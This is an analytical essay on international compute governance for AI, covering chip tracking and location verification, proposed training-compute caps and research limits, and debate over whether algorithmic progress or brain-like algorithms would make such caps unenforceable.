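Governments that want to restrict AI can currently take advantage of how much hardware it takes to train the best models. The largest data centers use about as much power as a million US homes, and analysts can find them in satellite images and permits. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a few large data centers hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. A small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and only a handful of suppliers provide the memory and equipment.

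*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. A state could hide a building, or divide a training run among several smaller buildings, but it would still need the chips. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

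Servers around the world could also estimate where newer chips are by timing their replies to signals. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 300 km from the server. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret identifying key and uses it to answer from another place.

Knowing where the chips are isn't enough to know what they are used for. Training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 278,000 H100-hours at full speed. A data center with 5,000 H100s could do it in 56 hours, or 0.6% of a year, so its owner would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time to show that no such training took place.

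Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between groups of chips is more promising. A group that answers users' questions sends out a few bytes per token. If several groups train copies of an 8-billion-parameter model together, they must exchange roughly 16 GB after every step, unless they use methods that communicate less. A slow connection would therefore obstruct training across groups while still allowing each group to answer questions.

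None of this works for gaming PCs. Byrnes noted in early 2023 that about 130,000 RTX 4090s had already been sold, mostly to individuals.

### A cap on training and limits on research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the most detailed set of rules based on chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and think that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would treat training runs according to size:

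| Compute for training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | prohibited |

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hidden cluster of that size could break the rule only slowly. People could still use existing AI models.

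The cap is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute, and the lower estimate for a current frontier model is 150 times as much. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives a looser example, with caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running AI. It counts the compute used to train a teacher model towards the total for any student, so a developer couldn't use distillation to get around the training cap. But 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be enough to run a million human-level AIs if Byrnes is right about the brain.

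Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to enforce. Inspectors would interview researchers, rely on whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues assume that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited research. They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and admit that governments don't yet have the will to adopt the agreement.

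They give three reasons for including the restrictions anyway. First, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about a factor of 3 a year, so a fixed cap gets weaker, and ordinary computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous models. Second, progress can come in jumps that give inspectors little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. Third, a different kind of AI might need far less compute from the start.

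### How long a cap would last

Barnett, who co-wrote the agreement, asks in *The Closing Window* what could make such rules impossible to enforce. He gives a range of 3× to 60× a year for the fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability. The difference matters enormously. Suppose a model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today is too dangerous to allow:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Falls below the 10²⁴ cap | Falls below the 10²² monitoring line | Fits into a year on one gaming GPU |
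|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.6 years | 8.8 years | 10 years |
| 10× | 2.2 years | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 60× | 1.2 years | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |

Governments could lower the cap each year, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because people can keep using a method once it has been published.

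The table leaves out memory limits, which might keep the cap effective for longer. Limiting the total memory of an unmonitored cluster would be one response to secret training on scattered computers.

Barnett would rather prevent the training of a dangerous model than try to control its use. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run the finished model. The parameters of the largest open models take up about 1 TB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. A government that said it had deleted a model would have no good way to prove it.

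Scher and Thiergart suggest developing specialised chips that can run models but not train them. Governments could let people buy such chips freely without giving them the means to train a new model. Taalas's HC1 already comes close to this design, since nearly all its weights are fixed in its circuits. If a model built into a chip this way turned out to be dangerous, nobody could correct it with a software update, and the manufacturer would have to recall the chips.

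### Forethought's case for relying on the cap

Forethought, by contrast, argues that if most past algorithmic gains depended on scale, then part of the 3× yearly improvement happened only because training runs kept growing. A cap would stop that growth, so the compute needed for a given ability would fall more slowly. The cap would then remain effective for longer, and governments would have less reason to ban research.

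Forethought estimates that from 2017 to 2025, better algorithms produced a 21,400-fold gain when training compute grew as it did in reality, but only a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 155-fold gain means that the compute needed for a given result halves about every 13 months, instead of every seven. At that slower rate, the compute needed for the dangerous model in the example would take almost eight years to fall below the 10²⁴ cap, compared with 4.6 years at 3× a year.

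A plan called *AI 2040* would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts this would work, because bigger runs make good algorithms easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one might need only a hundredth of the compute of an LSTM at today's scale, so researchers could hardly miss it.

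Forethought admits that its evidence comes mostly from the stage of training in which models learn to predict text. Nobody has measured how much the gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale, though Forethought suspects they do. The 13-month figure also comes from runs a million times smaller than the cap.

A bigger problem is that almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer. It would have abruptly weakened a cap that might otherwise have lasted for decades, because the compute needed at a fixed scale would have fallen much more slowly without it. Forethought's argument therefore weakens the claim that steady progress justifies banning research, but it does little to address the worry about sudden jumps and does not rule out a different kind of AI.

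### A new algorithm under the cap

Byrnes expects that kind of jump. He writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that once researchers know the new algorithm, the number of groups able to train superintelligence from scratch will probably be "in the tens of thousands". He thinks knowing where the giant data centers are and what they are running would help governments only slightly. He imagines researchers using about ten H100s, which the agreement would let anyone keep without monitoring.

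The cap's effect on a brain-like algorithm depends on how much computation the brain does. The table shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster, running at full speed, would take to train such an algorithm. Byrnes's guess of a thousandth of the compute used in 2022 is 2 × 10²² FLOP here because he is referring to GPT-4, which took more compute to train than PaLM.

| Training compute | FLOP | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
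|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's 2025 guess | 2 × 10²² | monitored | 2 weeks |
| 20 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Byrnes) | 6 × 10²² | monitored | 6 weeks |
| 20 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's central figure) | 6 × 10²³ | monitored | 14 months |
| 20 years at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's high end) | 6 × 10²⁵ | prohibited | 119 years |

If Byrnes's numbers are right, a group that ignored the rules could finish before anyone noticed, but at the high end of Carlsmith's range it would make no real progress, even with a correct theory of intelligence. An algorithm that couldn't use the H100's matrix circuits would take about 15 times as long in every row, turning Byrnes's two weeks into seven months.

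Cost wouldn't keep the number of groups small, since renting ten H100s at $2 an hour each for long enough to do 2 × 10²² FLOP at full speed would come to about $11,000. The groups would also need to know the algorithm, so the claim about tens of thousands of groups depends on somebody publishing or leaking it. Byrnes thinks a leading group with excellent secrecy could delay that by months at best.

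A commenter on the post expects big clusters to matter more than that. Early versions of a new algorithm would be inefficient, so they would need a lot of hardware to work well. In this view, someone with a much larger cluster would automate big parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming GPU could train a superintelligence. If so, inspectors at large data centers would have a chance to detect the new kind of AI early, and a cap could stop it at that stage.

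Byrnes answers that the early versions would look useless beside language models, so nobody would give them a large cluster. A cap on compute might even push talented people towards research on algorithms that need little of it, since that would be one of the few ways left to make progress. He already sees researchers who work on alternatives to language models presenting their work as the safer option.

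Governments could then try to control something other than chips. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) recommends paying more attention to algorithms, data, and computing power spread over many small machines. Controlling the algorithm Byrnes has in mind would mean regulating people who experiment with toy models and post the results online. He thinks this is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He notes that the United States once put export restrictions on an algorithm, and that they failed to stop it from spreading before the courts struck them down as unconstitutional.
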